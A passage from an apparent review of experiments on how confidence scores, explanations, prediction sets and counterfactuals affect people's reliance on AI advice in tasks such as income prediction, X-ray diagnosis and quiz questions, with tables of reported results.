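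The AI was perfectly calibrated for all players. The researchers varied the alignment by changing which cards the players saw. In the poorly aligned group, a pile with more red cards than the AI estimated tended to look less red than it was, and a pile with fewer tended to look more red. Players' confidence was therefore likely to be too low when red was more likely than the AI estimated.

The visible cards also affected how often the first guess was good, so the researchers compared the groups separately for rounds with good and bad first guesses. After a bad first guess, players in the two better-aligned groups moved to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the poorly aligned group. The limit in the researchers' alignment theorem probably doesn't explain this, since the best result a rational player could achieve hardly differed between the groups. Good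 alignment seems instead to have made the AI's estimates easier to use.

A real hospital or bank can't choose what its staff see in this way and would have to adjust the AI's scores instead. The researchers tested this by using data from 302 additional players to recalculate the scores for each level of player confidence. The largest alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong after good first guesses and weak after bad ones, where players needed more help. The researchers expect finer adjustments or more data to have a larger effect.

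### What readers infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots usually show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer by how it is written. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the probabilities the model assigned to them. The 301 participants read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o gave to exam or trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's probabilities.

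Discrimination, which measures how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, was 75% to 78% for the models' probabilities but only 59% or 60% for the readers' estimates. Guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that didn't reach the readers. On the exam questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models' answers too much.

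With GPT-3.5, readers had more confidence in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words) than in answers with short ones (34 words), and least in answers with no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

Readers were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases at random, so they simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the cases where the phrase happened to fit the model's probability. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a chatbot whose wording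 was reliable throughout. Such a chatbot might have worked better still, since people could have learned to rely on it.

However, the participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Participants agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they changed its answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. As with the income predictions, knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't give participants a better one, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

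Hedging is less useful when it isn't tied to the chance of error. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites evidence that hedged answers lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy. An AI's apparent certainty can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low, whether or not they saw an explanation of the uncertainty.

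### How often current models guess

Chatbots are poor at expressing doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which language models hedged little and gave their own explanations an average confidence of 94%, regardless of quality. A model can also decline to answer, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that most leading models seldom did.

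Newer models differ widely in how often they guess, instead of declining, when they can't give the right answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. It reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

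Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly 59% of the time and otherwise declines to answer, so it gives about 84 answers, 28% of them wrong. The second guesses wrongly only 4% of the time, so it gives about 62 answers, fewer than 3% of them wrong. A user who switches from one model to the other would need to place a very different amount of trust in the same confident sentence.

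A model that declines more often also withholds more correct answers, because models can't perfectly identify their own mistakes. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, discrimination typically lies between 70% and 85% on realistic factual questions, which is not much better than in the models that Steyvers and colleagues tested. In one example in the paper, a model could cut its error rate from 25% to 5% only by withholding more than half of its correct answers. If the user can check a doubtful answer, showing it with a warning that it may be wrong might be better than guessing confidently or declining.

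### Why the results differ

Much depends on what people can contribute themselves. The table compares some of these experiments:

| Study and task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, paintings (original advice) | 64% | 90% | 76% |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, incomes (original advice) | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, exam questions with GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 52% | 51% |
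| Li and colleagues, city photographs (average score of 70%) | 65% | 70% | About 77% |

The last figure is approximate because it adds the group's gain in accuracy to the average for people without help. People with AI did better than the AI alone only in that row. In that experiment, the researchers had chosen in advance which photographs the AI would get wrong, and participants could recognise some of those cities themselves. In the other rows, people would have done at least as well by accepting every answer the AI gave.

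Experts have more of their own knowledge to fall back on and may not need the scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced quiz players compete in teams. On some questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with scores and explanations, and then decided. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI's answers were right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, more than the 78% they would have scored by picking the right AI every time.

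Scores played little part in this success. One of the researchers watched recordings and noted the reasons players gave when they revised their answers. Players mentioned the scores in 2.2% of decisions, and those decisions were right only 52% of the time. They mentioned agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions, which were right 100% of the time, and their own knowledge in 35%, which were right 92% of the time. Relying on agreement can't always work, because the two AIs sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and in those cases teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time.

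The 52% comes from about 30 decisions at most, and players may have used scores without mentioning them. But different people had built the AIs, and the scores weren't comparable from one AI to another. When a question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. Over the tournament, the teams went from 27% right to 75% when choosing between AIs that disagreed. They had seen each AI succeed and fail, which gave them information that a percentage alone couldn't.

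The subject of the prediction can also matter. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They wrongly rejected its confident judgments that someone was lying, perhaps because people want more certainty before they call someone a liar.

People followed advice more readily when its confidence score was higher, whether the score appeared as a frequency, a percentage or a word, though none of these experiments compared the formats on the same task. Fregosi and colleagues chose words because researchers disagree about what percentages mean. One earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. Words are easier to read, but they hide differences that some decisions depend on. For example, a doctor who would operate at 95% confidence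 and wait at 80% can't tell which to do if both are labelled "high".

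## Experiments that show users decision indicators and alternatives

A confidence score can show a loan officer that a prediction may be wrong, but it doesn't give the officer a better answer. A list of the inputs that most affected the prediction might help the officer find one, because they can compare those inputs with what they know about the applicant. Alternatives might also help by showing what else could be true.

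### Feature contributions and transparent models

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy followed their experiment on confidence scores with a smaller one on explanations. Nine people guessed whether someone earned over $50,000, and then saw the model's prediction and a bar chart of how much each fact about the person contributed to that prediction, measured as a Shapley value. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen a confidence score.

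People with the chart switched to the model's answer about as often as people who saw only the prediction, whether the model's confidence was high or low. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three groups and was, if anything, lower with the chart. With nine people per group, the experiment could detect only large effects, so the chart may still have a modest benefit.

In theory, a reader can work out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means that the prediction could easily have gone the other way. The researchers suspect that people looked only at whether the top reasons made sense. Here are two invented cases, with the same conversion from score to probability as in the loan example:

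| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for an average person | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Marital status | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Education | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Age | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Chance of earning over $50,000 | 88% | 52% |

Marital status is the top reason for both predictions. A reader who sees only that reason will find them equally convincing, although the second has a confidence score close to 50%.

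A transparent model shows users more than a chart does, because they can see how it calculates every prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested such models in experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either few or many features, and participants either could or couldn't see how it worked. The researchers measured how well people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it on typical apartments, and whether they corrected it on unusual ones.

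People who saw a clear model with few features predicted its output better, but they didn't follow it more closely. Those who saw a clear model were also worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. Following a model's arithmetic may use up attention that people need to notice an unusual apartment.

### A biased model with its bias on display

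An explanation should be most useful when it exposes a flaw that any expert would recognise. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested such a case with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure, according to Physician's Weekly. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image explanations with the predictions, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

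Healthcare Dive reports these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with diagnosing without AI:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | About −9 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, which could easily be due to chance. Yet the University of Michigan points out that they showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the prediction and done no worse than without AI. The remaining loss of 9 points means many clinicians either didn't notice the problem or still gave the prediction some weight.

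Explanations of this kind have added little in other medical studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant.

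In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tried to give doctors evidence they could check by showing the AI's diagnosis alongside four X-rays of other patients in whom physicians had confirmed the same condition. The 69 participating physicians each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each of the four displays tested. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

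| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Prediction alone | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and saliency map | 65% | 25% |
| Prediction and example X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The researchers conclude that the example X-rays worked best, but a lead of 5 points over the prediction alone is weak evidence because each figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The X-rays in the last column were probably just hard, since accuracy on them was low even without AI. Accuracy on them stayed low with every display.

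### Written explanations of X-rays

Text can name a specific finding and describe its size and position, which a saliency map can't do. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students each review 80 chest X-rays. An AI suggested one diagnosis for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

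Across all cases, the four displays led to similar accuracy. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. On average, participants ranked text as the best display and maps as the worst, below no explanation. They also thought the AI was about 17% less accurate when it came with maps than when it came with text, although its accuracy was the same.

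Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from the diagnosis. For example, an explanation might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was comparatively accurate, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

The combination of text and map was the most useful display when right diagnoses had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the diagnosis, accuracy was 3.9 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Users can't tell which kind of case they have, so the benefit in a hospital would depend on how often the two match. The researchers chose cases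 that covered the whole range of explanation quality evenly, which routine X-rays wouldn't do.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that many experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't save users any work. In their account, people can accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to check the answer. They weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer worth the effort when doing the whole task isn't.

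The researchers tested this with mazes. Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points, the AI is right 80% of the time, and careful work always finds the right exit. With invented costs for the effort, the options are worth:

| Maze | Accept the AI's answer | Solve it alone | Check a highlighted path | Check written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 100 − 4 = 96 | 100 − 6 = 94 |
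| Large | 80 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 8 = 92 | 100 − 40 = 60 |

People solve the small maze themselves with or without an explanation. In the large maze, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice unless there is a highlighted path. A higher reward can also make solving the large maze alone the better choice. If a right answer is worth 300, solving it alone is worth 260 and accepting the AI's answer is worth 240.

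The real mazes had four possible exits, and the AI was right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted path went through a wall. The estimated reductions in over-reliance below are from the first study, with 340 people. They are relative to seeing the prediction alone and are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no effect.

| Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% interval |
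|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The effect is clear only in the largest maze, although the researchers had also expected one in the medium-sized maze. In a second study, describing the same path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than showing the prediction alone. In a third study, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. Over-reliance also fell when the payment for a right answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents.

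Mazes suit the theory unusually well because anyone can see when a path crosses a wall, which makes the answer wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's bar chart contained no such obvious sign of an error. A large contribution from marital status can't show that a particular person earns less than $50,000, so checking the prediction was as much work as making one. The theory correctly predicts that such a chart won't help.

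This account fits the results for the biased hospital model less well. Clinicians can easily see that bone is highlighted, but this shows only that the model based its prediction on something irrelevant, and they still have to diagnose the patient. That explains why the explanations didn't raise accuracy above the level without AI, but not why accuracy stayed so far below that level, unless clinicians failed to recognise the highlighted areas as irrelevant.

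The effect of the X-ray texts is even harder to explain as saving effort. Participants in the study by Kayser and colleagues spent longer on each X-ray with text (42.8 seconds) than without an explanation (36.0 seconds), yet they were more willing to accept some wrong suggestions with the text. People who saw the workings of the apartment model could also have ignored them without extra effort, but they did worse. The theory predicts well when people will bother to check, but it accounts less well for explanations that mislead or distract readers.

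In a fifth study, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much money people thought an explanation was worth. People valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow. This measurement keeps the theory from being circular, because researchers don't have to infer that checking takes a lot of effort from the fact that people didn't check. A similar measurement with doctors and X-rays would be a much tougher test of the theory.

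### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a three-stage experiment in which 27 participants solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. The explanations raised confidence but not accuracy.

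| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The prediction had the opposite effect, improving people's answers without making them more confident.

Two further experiments compared displays on the same kind of puzzle and on logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Each display had 20 participants, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions. These are some of the results:

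| Task and display | Agreed with right predictions | Corrected wrong predictions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI-written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Law questions, prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Law questions, AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Law questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
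| Law questions, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, the differences between displays could be due to chance. On the law questions, AI-written explanations were clearly best, and only with them did people beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They helped people both accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, which few explanations in other experiments have done.

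This fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check. Readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the wording of the question, but they have to match a text about a picture to shapes. However, the experts' explanations were also verbal and helped much less. The AI-written explanations also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the law questions, so their quality may have differed. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

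Showing the probability of each answer is one way to display alternatives. For the puzzles, the researchers calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if a computer had chosen the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far apart, and the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information that people didn't use, although the researchers did this calculation afterwards, using the same participants' answers.

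### Shortlists of possible answers

Prediction sets show alternatives without their probabilities. Cresswell and colleagues tested them in a randomised trial with three tasks. People identified the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw prediction sets that contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did.

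| Task | Sets containing the right answer | Average length | Advantage over the fixed list | Advantage over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last two columns give the difference in accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants. For emotions, the 0.4 advantage over the fixed list corresponds to 59.1% accuracy instead of 55.4%. All the advantages in the table are statistically significant, though prediction sets didn't consistently make people faster.

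The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which in effect indicated high model confidence. When the researchers repeated the emotion task with longer sets, averaging 2.77 answers, fewer sets had only one answer and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the information about confidence, and less from the alternative answers.

The trial had no group that saw only the model's first choice. For emotions, that choice was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it than they did with a prediction set. The same was true of names, but not of objects. An earlier trial by Babbar and colleagues compared prediction sets with single answers, but Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters picked some images because the model's first choice was wrong.

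People who saw the model's prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help on objects the model was poor at recognising, including batteries and buckets.

One proposal is to let users choose only from the set. Straitouri and colleagues first tested this with simulated experts, and a later trial compared real people who had to choose from the set with others who were free to ignore it. If people would otherwise answer as before, the restriction could change only the answers they would have chosen from outside the set. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people who were free to choose such answers did so in about 5% of object cases, 8% of emotion cases and 1% of name cases. The restriction would help if these answers are usually wrong, but do harm if people choose them because they have noticed that the right answer is missing from the set.

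### Reasons against the model's answer

A counter-explanation gives reasons why the model's answer might be wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason tested these explanations with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from a list of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

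When doctors' trust in the AI was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore showed some participants a counter-explanation only when their last trust rating was above 8. A counter-explanation might, for example, support a diagnosis of bronchitis but mention another possibility. When trust was above 8, over-reliance was 10% to 23% lower with counter-explanations than without them, and final accuracy was 8% to 20% higher.

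Counter-explanations were less useful when people saw them every time. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they saw no explanation. Ordinary supporting explanations were also less useful when shown every time, because they lowered the doctors' accuracy. When people saw them only when their trust was low, they rejected fewer right answers.

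In another experiment, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance on the science questions, even without an explanation. Some of the benefit of counter-explanations may therefore come from slowing people down. The method also requires a measure of the user's trust in the AI. The researchers couldn't estimate this accurately from people's behaviour, so a working system would have to keep asking users. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had only 20 or 30 people.

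### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposes dropping the recommendation in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The user chooses which possible answers to examine, the system presents evidence for and against each, and the user decides. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making very large numbers of decisions.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on the weight of evidence:

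weight = log [P(finding, if the hypothesis is true) / P(finding, if it is false)]

Suppose 60% of patients with a disease have a fever, compared with 20% of patients without the disease. A fever has a weight of log 3, or +1.1, in favour of the disease. If a clear scan occurs in 10% of patients with the disease and 50% of those without it, its weight is log 0.2, or −1.6. The screen can show the fever as evidence for the disease and the scan as evidence against it. It can also show the evidence for and against every other diagnosis the doctor is considering.

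In the experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this display than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied less on the AI. They also rejected right answers slightly more often than people who got a recommendation.

Other tests of similar ideas had more mixed results. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies. In the first, Ma and colleagues compared recommendations with a list of features for and against each answer, and with a list of only the features against the user's choice. Each of the three had advantages, and recommendations weren't always best. In the second, pilots who got continuous support while working out their own decision overrelied on the AI less often than pilots who got recommendations.

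In their own experiment, Reicherts and colleagues asked 21 people to put together an investment portfolio. One AI recommended funds, and another commented on a plan the participant had written. The comments led to slightly better decisions, while the recommendations gave people more new ideas for less effort. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) raises the same concern about Miller's approach, that weighing evidence takes more effort and many decision-makers may prefer to be given an answer.

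### What a loan officer could check

The displays that helped people notice errors let them compare the AI's answer with the case, for example by showing a path that went through a wall or an argument about a question they could reread. Counter-explanations and evidence for several answers also look promising, because they draw attention to what the AI may have missed. Written explanations persuaded people most, which helped on the law questions and hurt on the X-rays. Feature charts and heat maps usually made little difference.

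For the refused loan, a list of indicators would let an officer notice that the file shows a debt ratio of 35 when the applicant's papers show 28. But if the file is accurate and the prediction is wrong, the officer would find almost nothing to check in the list. Seeing evidence for and against refusal might prompt the officer to ask whether the applicant has a steady income from a second job, which the model did not use.

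## Experiments that show users counterfactual explanations

Researchers have proposed more than 100 ways to compute counterfactuals but have tried few of them on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on the subject, of which only 21% reported any test with users and about 7% tested a specific property of the method.

### What the trials measure

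Trials of counterfactuals ask participants to do different things, and success means something different in each case:

| Task | What success shows |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | The participant has learned how the model behaves |
| Accept or reject the model's answers | The participant can tell right answers from wrong ones |
| Decide cases with the model's help | The person and the model together decide well |
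| Rate the explanation | The participant likes it, trusts it or finds it clear |

Someone can do well at one of these tasks, such as predicting a model's decisions, catching its mistakes or making correct decisions with its help, and badly at the others. Suppose a bank's model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A loan officer who knows the model's formula can predict all 100 decisions, but the formula doesn't show which 20 are wrong. A colleague who has never seen the formula, but knows that one branch sends in outdated debt records, might catch several of them. An officer who accepts every prediction makes 80 correct decisions and catches no mistakes. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis list accuracy and agreement with the AI separately from over-reliance and under-reliance.

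Users' ratings of their own understanding can also differ from their performance. Warren and colleagues describe a trial of an app that advised people on insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the advice with an alternative rated their understanding of the app higher than people who saw no explanations did. But they were no better at predicting the app's advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

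### Explaining a confidence score

Most counterfactuals describe what would have changed the prediction. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023), Le, Miller and colleagues instead describe what would have changed the confidence score without changing the prediction. They imagine a user who asks why a model is 70% confident that an employee will leave, rather than 40% or less.

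Their score is not the probability that the prediction is right. As they spell out in an earlier version, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), it is the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers:

U(x) = |2P(x) − 1|

A prediction with an 80% chance of being right therefore has a score of 60%, and a coin toss has a score of zero. To explain a score, the computer looks for the changed input x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

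d(x, x′) + |U(x′) − T|

Here d is the distance from the real input x, with each feature scaled by its median absolute deviation, and T is the score the user asked about. The search has two conditions:

- The new score must be on the other side of T from the original score.
- The predicted class must stay the same.

In the loan example, the model gives a 65% chance that the applicant won't repay, which is a score of 29%. Suppose the loan officer asks why the score isn't below 20%. With an income of 44 instead of 40, the bank would still have refused the loan, but the score would have been just under 20% (a 60% chance of not repaying). The officer learns how sensitive the score is to income, but not whether the 65% was correct.

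Le and colleagues give the example of a married 63-year-old who works 12 hours a week in a service job. They asked for a score below 45%. The third row of this table converts their scores into ordinary probabilities:

| | Original | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Service | Manager | Skilled specialty |
| Confidence score | 57.8% | 30.1% | 42.1% |
| Probability of the predicted class | 79% | 65% | 71% |
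| Predicted income | Below $50,000 | Below $50,000 | Below $50,000 |

They tested two ways of showing this information. One was a table with the original values and the alternatives side by side. The other was a graph of the confidence score for every value of one feature, with the other features held constant. A graph makes a peak or a trend easy to see, but it covers only one feature at a time. A table can show changes to several features at once.

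### Two studies of tables and graphs

Le and colleagues ran one study on predicting incomes and another on predicting which employees would leave a company. Each had 90 participants, split equally into three groups that saw explanations as tables, explanations as graphs, or no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants saw three people for whom the model made the same prediction, and chose the person whose prediction the model would be most confident in. They gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and scored 0 if they said they didn't have enough information.

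In both studies, people with either kind of explanation understood the model better and trusted it more than people without one. Understanding didn't differ clearly between people shown tables and people shown graphs. In the income study, people shown graphs had more trust and satisfaction than people shown tables, but this wasn't the case in the employee study.

The gain in understanding is less impressive than it sounds, because the group without explanations never saw a confidence score. A random guess lost a point on average, so these participants did best to decline any question they couldn't work out from general knowledge. The groups with explanations could often copy the answer. For example, one question asked people to choose between a service worker, a manager and a skilled specialist, and the table above shows that the score is highest for service workers.

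The participants' written reasons support this reading. Le and colleagues classified 1,112 of them after removing 88 of poor quality. When a question involved categories such as occupation, 635 of the 690 correct reasons relied on the examples shown and did not mention any general relationship.

The coded mistakes from both studies add up as follows:

| Mistake | With tables | With graphs |
|---|---|---|
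| Reading the explanation backwards, such as choosing the lowest score | 40 | 38 |
| Assuming a straight-line relationship between categories | 39 | 21 |
| Being misled by a small difference | 7 | 6 |
| Choosing the value closest to an example | 8 | 0 |

In the employee study, which mostly showed categories as numbers, participants sometimes wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between a feature and the score. One participant wrote that employees at higher job levels had higher scores, when the peak was at level 2. Nobody made this mistake in the income study, which used words.

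One participant saw a table in which the model's confidence that an employee would leave was highest at a daily pay rate of 400, the lowest rate shown. Given a choice of 200, 201 and 247, the participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400. The correct answer was 200, because confidence rose as pay fell.

Other participants were too cautious to use what they had seen. Participants with tables said in 21 answers that there wasn't enough information because the person in the question differed from the person in the example, while participants with graphs never gave this reason. But participants with graphs declined to extend a trend beyond the end of the graph in 15 answers, compared with 3 answers from participants with tables.

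Neither study tested whether people made more accurate decisions. No participant had to judge whether a prediction was right, and Le and colleagues leave decision-making to future work. We therefore cannot tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Learning to predict an app

Warren and colleagues tested whether people could apply what they learned from explanations to new cases. Their 127 participants used an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app based its judgment on the person's weight, gender, drinks, drinking time and whether they had a full stomach.

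In a training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each guess. One group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another group also saw causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the correct answer. Everyone then guessed the app's answer for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

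| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who saw counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the result. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either group. The advantage of counterfactuals was similar in both phases, so it carried over to new cases. But it was small, at 4.6 points, or fewer than two extra correct answers out of 40.

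People liked causal explanations least, even though they predicted the app's results slightly better with them than without. They rated counterfactuals highest, but the lead over showing only the result could be due to chance.

Between training and testing, people in all three groups got better at questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not at questions about weight, drinks or time. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports that two later experiments by Warren's group, with over 330 people, also found counterfactuals about categories easier to understand than those about numbers. This suggests that people would find the counterfactuals in the loan example harder to understand, because income, debt ratio and years in the job are all numbers.

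The trial treated the app's answers as correct, so it couldn't show whether anyone would notice a mistake.

Some researchers now want to replace participants in such trials with AI models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares AI models' accuracy with a fixed human ranking that places counterfactuals first, causal explanations second and no explanation last. In the drink-driving experiment, only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was statistically clear, so a model that reproduced the whole ranking wouldn't necessarily be responding as people do.

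### Therapists who trusted the AI less

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested whether counterfactuals help people reject wrong advice from an AI. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking. The participants rated how fully the patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning back. They then saw the AI's rating and could change their own.

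Each participant used two displays. One showed a chart of the three most important features. The other added written counterfactuals, such as how much smaller certain shoulder and elbow movements would have to be for the AI to lower its rating from 2 to 0. With each display, participants judged eight cases, of which the AI got three right and five wrong.

With the counterfactuals, participants made 29 more right decisions out of 136. They accepted 39 fewer wrong outputs but rejected 10 more right ones. The pattern was very different for the two groups:

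| Group | Fewer wrong outputs accepted | More right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 of 35 (31%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Laypeople | 28 of 50 (56%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists followed the AI less often, and the drop was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. This helped them only because the AI was usually wrong. The laypeople became much better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, though they had also relied more on wrong outputs to begin with.

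The benefit would probably disappear with a better AI. If the combined rates stayed the same and the AI was right in 80 of 100 cases, people would accept about 9 fewer wrong outputs but reject about 16 more right ones. The gains and losses would cancel out if the AI was right about 70% of the time. People might respond differently to an AI that was usually right, but the model in this study was usually right on the full set of videos. Its F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy, were 93% for the movement and 79% for compensation.

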